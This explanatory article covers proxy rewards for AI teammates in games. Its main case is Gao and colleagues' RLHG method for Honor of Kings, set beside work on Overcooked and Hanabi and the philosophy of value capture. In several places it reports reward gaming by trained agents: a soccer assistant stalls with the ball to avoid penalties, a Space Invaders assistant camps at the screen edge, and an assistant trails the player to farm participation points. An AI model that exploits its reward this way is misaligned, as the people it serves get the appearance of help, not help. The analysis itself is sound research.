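# Proxy rewards for human partners: training an assisting agent on a stand-in for what a person values

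## What a proxy reward for a human partner is

An assisting agent is a program that helps a person with a shared task, for example as a teammate in a video game or a robot at a workbench. Designers often build such agents with reinforcement learning. The agent acts, a formula turns the result into a number called the reward, and training shifts the agent towards behaviour that increases the reward. No instrument measures how much a person values being helped, so designers use a proxy reward, which is a measurable substitute such as the number of opponents the person defeats.

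*Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy example to show why a proxy reward is needed. An agent and a person stand on opposite sides of an obstacle that only the agent can move, and their task is to get a coin. The agent can push the obstacle to the person's side, walk through and pick up the coin, or it can pull the obstacle towards itself so that the person can pick up the coin. A reward for getting the coin is the same either way, even though the person does nothing in the first case.

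### Task reward, true reward and proxy reward

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the odds of each action, in every situation. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the total reward over an episode with later rewards usually counted for less. If the rewards at successive steps are $r_1, r_2, r_3$ and so on, the return is

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

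where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The game-playing agent that Gao and colleagues started from used 0.998, at which a reward a thousand steps away still keeps about 13% of its value.

Three rewards matter when the agent's job is to help a person. The task reward is the score the game gives, such as one point for the coin in the coin scene, whoever picks it up. The true reward is what the person values in the interaction, and nobody observes it directly. The person might value picking up the coin, having some part in the work, or finishing quickly. The proxy reward is the measurable quantity that training uses in place of the true reward. In the coin scene, a designer might choose to give one point only when the person picks up the coin.

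Gao and colleagues train their assistant on a sum of two expected returns:

$$J = V + \alpha V_H$$

Here $V$ is the expected task return, $V_H$ is the player's expected return, and the weight $\alpha$ sets how much the player's return counts relative to the task return. The experiments use $\alpha = 2$.

Invented numbers for the coin scene illustrate the effect of the weight $\alpha$. Suppose the agent can take the coin at step 3 or clear the way so that the player reaches it at step 6, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. On task reward alone, taking the coin is worth 0.81 and helping is worth 0.59, so the agent takes the coin. Adding the player's point multiplies the value of helping by $1 + \alpha$, so helping is worth more once $\alpha$ passes about 0.37. At $\alpha = 2$, the agent would accept a delay of up to ten steps to let the player have the coin. The training score rises whether the player wanted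 to pick up the coin or wanted to finish quickly and now has a slower partner.

The problem in that last case is $V_H$, which stands for the player's return. A training program can only compute it from a proxy, because the true reward is not available. Gao and colleagues say they aim to train agents that help people towards stated goals, not to define or infer those goals accurately. A high $J$ is therefore evidence about the player only to the extent that the proxy is.

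Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy by picturing some ordinary range of behaviour and picking a quantity that tracks the objective within it. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator, the true aim is to cut total commuting time and the proxy is average vehicle speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. They therefore define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that some existing policy produces. The correlation may not hold once training has changed the behaviour.

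In their account, the true reward is whatever the system's designer intends. When the system is an assistant, the designer writes a formula that affects someone else, the player, so the proxy can go wrong even when it captures exactly what the designer intended.

### Standing in for what a player wants and for how a player acts

The assistant also needs a partner to train with. Reinforcement learning takes far more games than volunteers could play, so researchers usually replace the person with a simulated player, a program based on a guess about how people act. Many papers call this program a "human proxy". The term is easy to confuse with "proxy reward", which is a guess about what people want.

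Researchers usually build simulated players from records of real play. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, recorded around 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens from the cooking game Overcooked. They then trained networks to predict what a person did in each situation, a method called behaviour cloning. They used half the records to build a partner for training the assistant and the other half to build a separate partner for testing it. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, worked with 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games of the card game Hanabi from an online community. They also began with behaviour cloning, then improved the simulated players by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting from the human style of play.

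The easiest training partner to obtain is a copy of the agent itself. Training with such copies, called self-play, has produced very strong players of competitive games such as Go. Carroll and colleagues use two small game trees to explain why it carries over badly to cooperation, where a partner's mistakes hurt both players instead of helping the agent as an opponent's would. In the competitive tree, the agent plans for a perfect opponent and expects a reward of 3, but it gets 7 when a human opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative tree, the agent expects its partner to find the best joint move, worth 8, but the team gets 1, the worst possible result, when the human partner chooses differently.

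Agents that train together can also develop private codes. Carroll and colleagues mention Hanabi agents that learned to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that a teammate's newest card was playable, which no person would understand straight away. Self-play agents have averaged 24.61 out of 25 points in Hanabi, as Dizdarević and colleagues note, but such agents still tend to do poorly with new partners.

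An assistant can fail because either the reward or the simulated person is a poor stand-in, even if the other is sound. Carroll and colleagues trained on the game's own score, so the reward was not in doubt, but a poor simulated player still made the assistant worse. In two of the five kitchens, their cloned players were weak models of people, and the assistant trained with them lost most of its advantage over the self-play agents. A planning agent that relied on the cloned player got stuck in loops when it was paired with the separate test partner.

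The coin scene can also show the opposite failure. Suppose a simulated player perfectly copies a particular person, who walks through and picks up the coin whenever the way is clear. The person does this out of politeness and would rather the agent had carried on with what it was doing. The simulated player predicts every action correctly, but the proxy reward wrongly credits the agent with having pleased the person.

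Both guesses enter the same term of the objective, $V_H$, which is the reward the player can expect when the assistant and the player act together. Computing it requires a reward formula and a model of the player's behaviour. Gao and colleagues modelled the player with JueWu-SL, a fixed program that plays at the level of the top 1% of people. An assistant that learns what helps such a player may not have learned what helps an average one. More data on how people move would improve the simulated player, but would not be enough to show which outcomes people care about.

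### The test games

Most of the evidence on assisting agents comes from cooperative games, and three of them recur.

Overcooked is a video game about running a kitchen against the clock. In the simplified version that Carroll and colleagues built for research, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and carry it to a serving area. Each soup served earns the players a shared reward of 20, and a test episode lasts 400 steps. How much the cooks need each other depends on the kitchen's layout. Neither can serve a soup alone in Forced Coordination, while in Counter Circuit working together is optional but passing onions across the counter is quicker than carrying them around it.

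Hanabi is a card game for two to five players who can see everyone's cards except their own. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) set out the rules in *The Hanabi Challenge* and proposed the game as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and the team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint points out every card of one colour or rank in a teammate's hand. It uses one of eight shared tokens, and discarding a card restores one. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses one of its three lives. The team scores a point for each card on the stacks, up to 25, but scores zero if it loses all three lives. There are too few hints to describe every card, so good players also consider why a teammate chose to give a particular hint at that moment.

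Honor of Kings is an online battle game between two teams of five. Each player controls one hero, and a team wins by destroying the crystal in the other side's base. Gao and colleagues put one person on a team with four agents. Their task reward covers more than the win. Destroying the enemy base adds 4, killing an enemy hero adds 1, dying subtracts 1, and each unit of gold adds 0.005. Designers chose those weights to guide the agent towards winning, so the task reward used in training is already a stand-in for victory, even before they consider what the human teammate enjoys.

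Games suit this work because a program can score them exactly once researchers agree on a scoring rule. *The Convention Gap* (2026), a study of Hanabi, records two scores for each game between AI players. The strict score falls to zero when the team loses its last life, while the partial score still counts the cards already played. A team that loses its last life after playing 20 cards therefore gets a strict score of 0 and a partial score of 20.

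Games are also short, so researchers can question players right afterwards. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) had people play a 45-second round of Overcooked with each of two partners, then asked which they preferred. In *CooT* (2025), Overcooked players ranked the agents by how well they felt each one cooperated. Gao and colleagues collected ratings after every match of Honor of Kings, which took 10 to 20 minutes. A researcher can compare the score with the player's opinion while the game is still fresh, which is hard to do with an assistant someone uses for months.

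The score can miss part of what a person values. McDonald and Gonzalez point out that people may care about how they reach an outcome as well as the outcome itself, and that research on human-AI teams has mostly measured performance. The coin scene has a parallel in Overcooked, where many layouts let one cook do everything while the other idles. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) counted how often one player's action set up a useful later action by the other, such as leaving an onion on the counter that the partner then put in the pot. When people played with four published agents in Forced Coordination, this count correlated strongly with the task reward (0.81). In Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional, the correlation was only 0.19. People there kept trying to cooperate, but the agents failed to take up between 70% and 98% of the openings they offered.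 The study measured teamwork rather than enjoyment, and a player who likes working alone might not mind. But the soup count in Counter Circuit would hardly show that the agents had ignored people's attempts to cooperate.

Overcooked also has a weakness of its own. *OvercookedV2* (2025) finds that the original benchmark poses no meaningful challenge in zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with an unfamiliar partner without practicing together, and warns against trusting methods tested only on that benchmark. In all three games, every player knows from the start what counts as winning, whereas people outside games often have not settled what they are trying to achieve, even in their own minds.

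### Assuming that the agent knows the reward

Early experiments on cooperation between people and trained agents mostly left out the person's true reward. Carroll and colleagues trained their assistant on the soup score and, as a deliberate simplification, assumed that the score was also all the person wanted. The fuller problem is an assistance game, in which the person and the agent share one reward that only the person knows. The agent must work out what the person wants while also learning to coordinate with them, and reinforcement learning with neural networks handles both at once badly. Assistance games small enough to solve leave little room for strategy. Giving the agent the reward from the start lets researchers study coordination separately.

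The assumption was reasonable for that purpose, and it produced a clear result about self-play. But it also makes the task reward, the true reward and the proxy reward the same number, so a model of the player can only be wrong about how they act. In the coin scene, the three rewards differ. Even an agent that knows the task reward and predicts the person's movements perfectly has no reason to clear the way until someone decides what the person gets out of it and expresses that as a number.

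## Writing a player's goals as a reward function

For Honor of Kings, Gao and colleagues made that decision by asking players. The game's provider helped them recruit 30 people with more than three years' experience, half from the top 1% of players and half from the top 30%. Each person could add their own goals and vote for up to five from a list of eight: winning, a high MVP score, more highlights, more kills, few deaths, high participation, more resources and more visible information. The MVP ("most valuable player") score, which is the game's rating of how well one person played, got more votes than winning. Participation, highlights and resources were also in the top five.

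Winning was already part of the task reward, so Gao and colleagues built the player's reward from the four personal goals. The result is an event-based reward, which adds up game events, each multiplied by a fixed weight:

$$R_H = \sum_i w_i n_i$$

Here $n_i$ is how much of item $i$ the player collects and $w_i$ is its weight. The full list is short.

| Goal | What the program counts | Weight |
|---|---|---|
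| MVP score | Killing an enemy hero | 1 |
| | Dying | −1 |
| | Assisting in a kill | 1 |
| | Hitting an enemy hero | 0.3 |
| | The hero's health, to the fourth power | 3 |
| Participation | Percentage of players taking part in the team fight | 1 |
| Highlights | A double, triple, quadruple or quintuple kill | 2 |
| Resources | Picking up a red or blue buff (a temporary bonus) | 1 |
| | Picking up a health cake, which restores health | 1 |

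Health and participation accrue continuously. The other items count only when the event happens.

### From enjoyment to a table of weights

The number this table produces is several steps removed from a player's enjoyment. Gao and colleagues treat the experience of a match as the goals the player expects to achieve in it, which leaves out things people enjoy without aiming for them, such as a close finish or a joke with a friend. The answers also depend on the eight listed options, which are all things a game can easily count. None of them mentions keeping a friend alive or trying out an unfamiliar hero. Participants could write in such a goal, but someone ticking boxes may not think to. Every vote also counts equally, whether the person plays only for the MVP score or ticked it as an afterthought.

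Turning the goals into statistics loses more detail. "Highlights" became multiple kills, so a last-second rescue earns nothing under that heading, even if the players remember it well. A health cake earns the same reward whether the player was about to die or barely hurt. The table replaces the MVP score with five of its components. The task reward that Gao and colleagues list for winning matches includes the same five with the same weights, so the largest part of the player's reward scores the player's fighting just as the task reward scores an agent's.

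The weights set how much each item is worth relative to the others, and the survey had no questions about that. A kill is worth the same as an assist, and a death cancels out either one. Two separate kills earn 2, while a double kill earns 4 because the reward for a highlight is added. Health has a steeper effect than its weight suggests. If the program measures health as a fraction of the maximum, a hero contributes 3 at full health, 1.23 at 80% and 0.19 at half. The first few wounds therefore reduce the reward most, which penalizes players who like to stand in front of teammates and take the hits.

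Finally, the same reward table is used for every player. Visible information was not among the top five goals in the vote, so it was left out of the player's reward, even though the task reward gives an agent 0.3 for exposing an invisible enemy. Someone who loves scouting therefore gets no credit for it in the reward that is supposed to represent them. The voters were also all experienced, whereas Gao and colleagues suggest that game companies could use such assistants to keep beginners interested, and a beginner might care most about not feeling lost.

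None of this contradicts the researchers' limited aim of helping people towards stated goals. They mention that designers could learn a reward from human feedback, and their training method would work equally well with a better table. When they trained agents on this table, the counted events did increase, though that may not suit every player.

### A player who would rather protect a friend

Suppose someone plays mainly to protect a friend. This person is invented, but the weights are the real ones. In a typical match, the player finishes with 1 kill, 2 deaths and 12 assists. Leaving out the continuous items, and assuming that hits, buffs and cakes stay the same from match to match, the score is

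$$1 - 2 + 12 = 11.$$

Now add an assistant that has learned to wear enemies down and leave the last blow to the player. The player finishes with 7 kills, 2 deaths, 6 assists and 2 highlights, which scores

$$7 - 2 + 6 + (2 \times 2) = 15.$$

The proxy reward has risen by more than a third, but assists, the closest recorded measure of the play this person enjoys, have halved.

Kills and assists add up to 13 in both matches, so swapping one for the other doesn't change the score. The whole gain comes from the two highlights. A designer could make the original match score higher by raising the weight on assists above about 1.67. But then the assistant would do best by taking kills itself and leaving the assists to the player, which would annoy people who want kills.

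Reweighting also can't recover the parts of protecting that the table leaves out. If the player blocks an attacker and the friend gets away, there is no kill or assist to count, and the only likely changes are a few hits and a drop in the player's health. If the player dies to let the friend escape, the score falls by 1, even though the player might consider that the best moment of the match.

### Earlier attempts to write "helpful" by hand

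Designers had tried to reward helpfulness before, without surveying anyone. *Winning Isn't Everything* (Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues, 2019), from the games company Electronic Arts, describes an attempt to build a teammate for a sports game that would complement a person's style, for example by defending when the person liked to attack. The assistant played in a simplified simulator with two players on each side. It gained 1 point when its team scored and lost 1 when the opponents scored, and it gained or lost 0.8 when it personally won or lost the ball. Simple rule-based programs played its weak teammate and both opponents.

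The assistant they trained to help the weak player did 54% of all the scoring in the match, against 20% for its partner. They then trained a second assistant with the same reward, using this strong scorer as its partner. The second assistant became a defender, winning the ball back and passing it forward, and did only 26% of the scoring.

The reward did not account for what the partner wanted. The assistants seem to have taken whichever role earned more points with a given partner. With a strong attacker, this happened to produce the behavior the designers intended. A beginner might welcome a teammate who scores most of the goals if they want to win, but not if they want to score, because they would spend much of the match watching. Zhao and colleagues tested the assistants only with programs as partners, so the results can't show how a human beginner would feel in either case.

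They also repeated the training with a different learning algorithm, and that assistant learned to keep the ball in its own half until time ran out. The rule-based opponents never chased it there, so it never incurred the 0.8-point penalty for losing possession.

In *Using reinforcement learning to design an AI assistant*, Krishnan, Jyothish and Jia (2021) added an assistant's ship to Space Invaders, a game about shooting rows of aliens, and made the assistant's reward depend on how the player was doing. The player had five lives and the assistant was invulnerable. The assistant lost 20 points whenever the player lost a life and gained 80 for a win. It also earned up to 50 points for each alien it shot, depending on the alien's distance and the player's remaining lives. When the player had more than three lives, distant aliens earned the most, which encouraged the assistant to leave nearby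 ones alone. When the player had fewer than three, nearby aliens earned the most.

This is a sensible idea of help, but the trained assistant didn't always act on it. In some games it moved to the left edge of the screen, stayed there and shot whatever came past. The marching aliens reached the edge sooner or later, and the reward included no penalty for waiting. Krishnan and colleagues attributed the behaviour partly to too little training, but also noted that an agent sitting at the edge could still collect the maximum score. The weights may have contributed too. A single distant alien could earn the assistant 50, more than the 40 it lost when the player died twice, although losing the whole game carried a further large penalty.

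A few people then tried the assistant. Most said it acted with purpose and helped them win, but most also found it more like a competitor than an assistant. One disliked having an invincible teammate that could win the game alone. The reward included the player's lives and distance from each alien but had no term for whether the player wanted to take the shot.

Some newer reward designs try to include the player's feelings. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *CollabBench* that a high team score proves little if the human partner could say "I was just there for the ride". They train language-model agents with an efficiency reward for the whole game and an "affective" reward at each step, meant to encourage supportive behaviour. Another language model judges how helpful, trustworthy and empathetic the agents are. People in their user study also rated agents trained this way higher on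 those qualities, which is some evidence that the approach tracks real opinions. Still, the judging model is one more stand-in for the player, and it may recognise supportive messages more easily than support that the player needed.

### The dispute over what is wrong with proxies

In *Value Capture*, C. Thi Nguyen (2024) is concerned with people who adopt a metric as their own goal. Value capture happens when someone with rich or still unsettled values meets a simplified version of them and lets it dominate their decisions without adapting it. Nguyen describes a couple on holiday who skipped the opera and cancelled dinners with friends because they hadn't reached their fitness trackers' daily step count. Using a step count while regularly checking whether it still serves one's health is not value capture.

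Nguyen argues that people do better when they can adjust their goals based on how it feels to live by them. As a rock climber, Nguyen was miserable trying to move up the standard difficulty scale and much happier after deciding to look for elegant climbs. An institution's metric is hard to adjust this way because it has to mean the same thing for everyone. A better metric would not solve the problem, since the uniformity that makes a number useful to an institution also makes it a poor fit for individuals.

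The voters in the Honor of Kings survey had played for years in a game that rates every performance. Their votes can't show whether they put the MVP score above winning because it reflects what they enjoy or because the rating has replaced what they used to enjoy.

Voting on shared goals has another drawback, which Nguyen calls value swamping. In an example based on Nguyen's own university, humanities staff campaigned for more posts and a more diverse faculty. Nguyen also wanted to push for creative work, but the group left it off the list because they had no way to track creativity over the years. A survey of players could omit "protecting a friend" for the same reason.

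The objection is weaker inside games than outside them. Nguyen thinks clear, artificial goals are part of the pleasure of playing, and discussed in a 2026 talk at the University of Utah why scoring systems can feel stimulating in games and alienating elsewhere. Someone who chases the MVP score for an evening may be having the fun they wanted.

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), a response to Nguyen, Sven Neth agrees that something goes wrong in Nguyen's cases but finds it unclear what. Every proxy leaves something out, and people often can't do without one. Neth thinks the problem is maximising the proxy. When time and effort are limited, improving the measured features eventually takes time and effort away from the unmeasured ones. A university department that maximises its publication count may do more good research at first, then start submitting many variations of the same paper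 to journals. Using the same count in moderation might do no harm. Neth works out conditions under which increasing the proxy further must eventually make things worse, and presents the result as vindicating Nguyen's worry.

Neth focuses on proxies that omit features, but also describes proxies that include the right features with oversimplified weights and proxies that measure something merely correlated with the goal. The Honor of Kings table arguably has all three faults. It omits rescues, gives every assist the same reward as a kill, and uses multiple kills as a sign of excitement.

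The two diagnoses differ when one party holds the values and another does the maximising. Suppose the protective player never looks at the MVP score. By Nguyen's definition there is no value capture, because the score doesn't affect the player's decisions. But the assistant still pushes the score up, and the player no longer gets the kind of match they like. Neth's account covers this case, which makes it the better guide to training an assistant. The training program has no richer values to check the score against, so it can't use the proxy in the controlled way that Nguyen allows.

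Nguyen's account matters more over time. A player who receives seven kills every night might come to want them and so vote for highlights in the next survey. The designer would take that vote as confirming that the table had been right from the start.

### What a designer has to choose, and how mistakes show

Anyone who writes such a reward has to answer the questions below. A designer could look for the signs in match records or in what players say afterwards.

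| Choice | Possible error | Sign in play |
|---|---|---|
| Which goals to offer players | The list lacks what a player enjoys | Players ignore the kills that the assistant sets up, or their statistics improve and their ratings don't |
| Which statistic stands for each goal | The count rises without the goal | Double kills pile up in fights that no longer affect the match |
| How much each event earns | The assistant trades away play that the person values | A player's assists keep falling while kills rise |
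| Whose events earn the reward | The assistant does the work itself | The assistant takes most of the scoring, as it did beside the weak player in the tests by Zhao and colleagues |
| Whether waiting costs anything | The assistant can earn its reward without helping | The assistant stalls or stays in one spot, as it did in the game that Krishnan and colleagues built |
| Whether everyone gets the same weights | The table suits an average that describes few real players | The average rating looks fine, but scouts or protectors rate the assistant far lower than other players do |

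A designer can use match records alone to detect an assistant that stalls or takes most of the scoring. The records would also show that the protective player's assists had halved, but not whether the player minded. The designer has to ask the player, who would have no obvious way to answer using the same list of eight goals.

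## Rewarding the assistant for helping

A designer who has a formula for the player's reward can add it to the task reward and train the assistant on the sum. The assistant is then also rewarded when the player achieves something without help. If the obstacle in the coin scene is already out of the way, for example, the player walks over and takes the coin, and the assistant earns a point for whatever it was doing at the time, even if it was standing still.

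Gao and colleagues call this the human-agent credit assignment problem. Credit assignment means working out which actions caused a reward. They worry that an assistant that earns points for the player's own success will learn useless behaviour and may lose its ability to win. On their conference poster, they also note that goals that are easy for players to reach are easy for an exploring agent to come across, so unearned points could shape its habits early on.

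People who train robots face a similar problem. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) covers robots that a person can take over when something goes wrong. If the person rescues a failing attempt and it then succeeds, rewarding every step would reinforce the mistakes that made the rescue necessary. Its method therefore assigns credit or blame for the outcome only to the robot's actions after the person hands back control. A battle game has no handover, because the player and the assistant act at the same time for the whole match.

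### Adding the player's reward directly

Gao and colleagues built their assistants from Wukong, an existing agent that plays Honor of Kings about as well as the top 1% of people. Wukong had learned only to win, playing in teams made up only of agents. The simplest assistant, which they call Human Reward Enhancement (HRE), is Wukong trained further with the player's reward added to the task reward.

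After each action, the training program compares what happened next with what the assistant could have expected. The difference is the action's advantage. For the player's reward, it is

$$A_H = G_H - V_H(s)$$

Here $G_H$ is the return the player went on to collect, and $V_H(s)$ is a neural network's forecast of that return from situation $s$, given how the assistant currently plays. A second advantage, $A$, is computed the same way for the task reward. Training makes an action more likely when $A + \alpha A_H$ is positive and less likely when it is negative.

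In the simulated test, four copies of each agent played alongside a simulated player, JueWu-SL, against a fixed team of four Wukong agents and another JueWu-SL. Each kind of agent played 10,000 matches. The simulated player did significantly better with HRE than with Wukong on all four personal goals from the survey. But the team's win rate fell so far that Gao and colleagues left HRE out of their later test with people.

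The researchers saw HRE follow the player through entire matches. It also followed the player more often than any other agent, as measured by "follow rate". They concluded that HRE was pursuing the participation and highlight rewards even when that hurt the chances of winning, and they blamed the credit problem.

### Subtracting what the player would have achieved anyway

Their remedy is to reward only the part of the player's success that would not have happened with the original agent. They call this part the human gain. The method, Reinforcement Learning from Human Gain (RLHG), has two stages.

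In the first stage, the original agent stays unchanged and plays many matches with the simulated player. A network learns from these matches to forecast the player's return from any situation. This forecast, $V_0(s)$, estimates how well the player would do with teammates that aren't trying to help.

In the second stage, that network stays fixed while the assistant changes. After each action, the program takes the return the player went on to collect and subtracts the forecast:

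$$\Delta = G_H - V_0(s)$$

If this gain is positive, the player did better than the forecast for play with the original agent. Another network learns the average positive gain in each situation, $\hat\Delta(s)$, using only the samples in which the gain was above zero. The program then compares each gain with that average:

$$\hat{A}_H = \Delta - \hat\Delta(s)$$

This number is positive only if an action helps more than helpful actions usually do. The program adds $\alpha\hat{A}_H$ to the task advantage $A$, just as HRE adds $\alpha A_H$.

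As an example with invented numbers, suppose the forecast is 5 and the assistant has three options near a monster that gives a bonus to whoever kills it. The player's return is 7 if the assistant leaves the monster to the player, 5 if it does something else, and 4 if it kills the monster itself. The gains over the forecast are 2, 0 and −1. Only the first is positive, so the average positive gain is 2, and subtracting it from each gain leaves final signals of 0, −2 and −3. Training on these signals makes the last two options less likely. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the helpful option becomes more likely even though its own signal is 0.

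A choice like this came up when people later played with the agents. In one match, Wukong competed with a participant for a monster and took it, while the RLHG assistant left the monster alone in a similar situation. The gain network credited the assistant for holding back. Human gain is measured relative to the original agent, so an assistant can earn it just by no longer getting in the player's way.

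The first stage took 12 hours and the second took 40, on a cluster with 49,600 processor cores and 288 graphics cards. Training only on helping had made the agent somewhat worse at winning, so half of the second-stage matches used teams made up entirely of agents. The assistant also received a summary of the player's recent history, meant to let it adapt to different people, although it trained with only one simulated player.

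In the simulated matches, the RLHG assistant improved most of the player's statistics more than HRE did, and the win rate fell only slightly. It also followed the player more than Wukong did, though Gao and colleagues judged from watching that most of this following was useful.

They then varied $\alpha$, the weight on the player's reward. As $\alpha$ rose, the simulated player's results improved and the win rate fell. When $\alpha$ was too large, the win rate dropped a lot and the player's MVP score fell too. A losing team probably scores fewer kills and dies more often, so putting too much weight on the player's goals can hurt one of them. They chose $\alpha = 2$ because it improved the player's results considerably while lowering the win rate only a little.

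Gao and colleagues also tried letting the assistant help only when its value network's estimate of the team's prospects was above a threshold. A higher threshold produced more wins but weaker results on the player's goals. The threshold could be set high for a player who cares mostly about winning and low for one who wants highlights.

### Why the subtraction should make no difference on average

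The two quantities RLHG subtracts, $V_0(s)$ and $\hat\Delta(s)$, depend on the situation but not on the assistant's action. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a quantity a baseline, and it is a standard result that subtracting one leaves the expected policy update unchanged.

The proof is short. A policy-gradient method, the kind used here, moves the policy in the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, written $\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$, multiplied by the signal for that action. If the signal includes a baseline $b(s)$, the baseline's average contribution over all the actions the policy might choose is

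$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities add up to 1, so an equal push on every action cancels out. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against interpreting a baseline as a penalty or an extra reward.

HRE subtracts a baseline too. If the assistant currently chooses each of the three options near the monster a third of the time, HRE's forecast is the average return, 5.33.

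| Assistant's choice | Player's return | HRE signal | RLHG signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the monster to the player | 7 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Do something else | 5 | −0.33 | −2 |
| Take the monster | 4 | −1.33 | −3 |

Every RLHG signal is 1.67 lower than the HRE signal beside it, so the differences between the options are the same in both columns. Averaged over many samples, both methods therefore change the odds by the same amount.

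This undermines the credit explanation for HRE's failure. If the player is about to pick up a coin whatever the assistant does, HRE's forecast already includes that coin, so an idle assistant gets a signal of about zero. Even a method that used the player's raw return would reward every action equally here, so the unearned credit would cancel out over enough samples, though it would add noise to any single sample.

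In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to pairs of language models. A "Thinker" writes out reasoning and a "Solver" gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is the pair's score minus the score the Solver gets alone. The paper proves that this subtraction leaves the expected update unchanged, and that it reduces noise if the Solver's solo score is a better baseline than zero.

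In one set of tests, the method beat a shared reward by 1 to 2.2 percentage points for all four models on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. On AMC23, another problem set, it raised one model's accuracy from 42.5% to 52.5% and lowered another's from 57.5% to 45%. These uneven results are consistent with a method that changes the noise in training but not the training goal.

### Where the difference could come from

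HRE and RLHG still produced very different assistants, so something in the training must have mattered. One candidate is a filter that discards unhelpful samples. In one version of their paper, Gao and colleagues say they apply the filter both when updating the policy and when training the gain network. But the formula for the policy update contains no filter, the final conference version mentions one only for the gain network, and the pseudocode in both versions updates the policy on every sample.

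A filter on the policy update would be an odd choice anyway. In the monster example, the only sample left would have a signal of 0, so the assistant would learn nothing about helping. If there were a second helpful option with a return of 6, chosen as often as the first, the average positive gain would drop to 1.5 and the two helpful options would get signals of 0.5 and −0.5. Training would discourage one of the helpful actions and ignore the harmful one. The actual program may differ from the pseudocode, but the published method gives no reason to think that a filter solved the problem.

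Lower noise is not a convincing explanation either. In the example, HRE's signals average zero, while RLHG's average −1.67. The mean of the squared signals is about 1.6 for HRE and 4.3 for RLHG, so RLHG's updates would be noisier.

A baseline can also affect which option a program learns to choose. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) trained a small program to choose between three options worth 1, 0.7 and 0. They compared a high baseline and a low one that produced equally noisy updates. With the low baseline, most choices looked better than expected, so the program repeated them, and some runs got stuck on the 0.7 option. With the high baseline, the program kept shifting away from its recent choices, and all 15 runs found the best option.

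When the networks are accurate, RLHG's baseline is at least as high as HRE's, because the average of the positive gains can't be lower than the average of all the gains. This could have kept RLHG's assistant exploring while HRE's settled into following the player. But HRE already had some protection against getting stuck, because its baseline was a forecast of the expected return. With that kind of baseline, the runs by Chung and colleagues also reached the best option, and *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) likewise finds that it helps mainly by making updates less aggressive.

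The cancellation also assumes that the current policy produced the data, but large training systems often learn from matches played by slightly older versions of the agent. Wukong's training algorithm also clips updates, limiting their size. Under these conditions, the choice of baseline can change the expected update. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) finds that with clipping, a higher baseline can make a policy more certain of its choices, the opposite of the effect Chung and colleagues observed. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that shifting the baseline in one training method amounts to adding a term that keeps the policy close to the one that produced the data. It is hard to predict how these effects would combine in a five-player battle game.

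The networks' errors could also matter. HRE's forecast must be updated as the assistant changes, while RLHG's first forecast stays fixed. This makes RLHG's forecast steadier, but it comes from matches with the original agent and may be wrong in situations that only the new assistant creates.

The choice of $\alpha$ also favoured RLHG in the comparison. Gao and colleagues gave both assistants the same value, but the published tests of different values covered only RLHG. HRE might have won more matches with a smaller weight on the player's reward.

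### Following the player for the participation reward

The reward table gives the assistant a more direct reason to follow the player. The participation reward depends on how many players join a team fight, so an assistant that follows the player into every fight raises the reward whether or not it helps. The fault is in the proxy, which counts presence as participation. There is no credit error to correct, because the assistant earns the reward through its own actions.

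RLHG would reward pointless following for the same reason that HRE does, even though it subtracts the original agent's results. Wukong, the original agent, mostly ignored the player, so an assistant that turns up at more fights produces more participation than the forecast and receives a positive gain.

The simulation results suggest that the proxy isn't the whole explanation either. Both methods are meant to increase the same objective, the task return plus $\alpha$ times the player's return. If constant following were the best way to do that, a well-trained RLHG assistant should have learned it too. Instead, the RLHG assistant won more matches than HRE and did better on most of the player's goals. HRE probably settled on a behavior that earned high reward early in training and failed to find a better one.

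That inference is uncertain because the training objective can't be calculated from the published statistics. HRE may have scored higher on the objective by collecting more of the continuous rewards, even though its published results look worse. Two further training runs would help distinguish between the explanations. One would train HRE without the participation reward, to see whether it still followed the player. The other would give HRE a higher baseline and change nothing else.

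### The test with people

The same 30 players who had voted on the goals then played with the agents. Gao and colleagues reported results separately for the top 1% ("high-level") and the top 30% ("general-level"). Each person played 20 matches with four agent teammates, which were either Wukong or RLHG assistants in random order, without being told which. The agents' reactions were slowed from 193 to 320 milliseconds, closer to those of skilled people. After every match, the players answered four questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

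| | High-level, Wukong | High-level, RLHG | General-level, Wukong | General-level, RLHG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation rate | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources | 5.30 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.80 |
| Rating: reasonable behaviour | 2.81 | 4.06 | 2.03 | 3.60 |
| Rating: help with own goals | 2.94 | 4.14 | 2.10 | 3.50 |
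| Rating: gaming experience | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |
| Rating: overall preference | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

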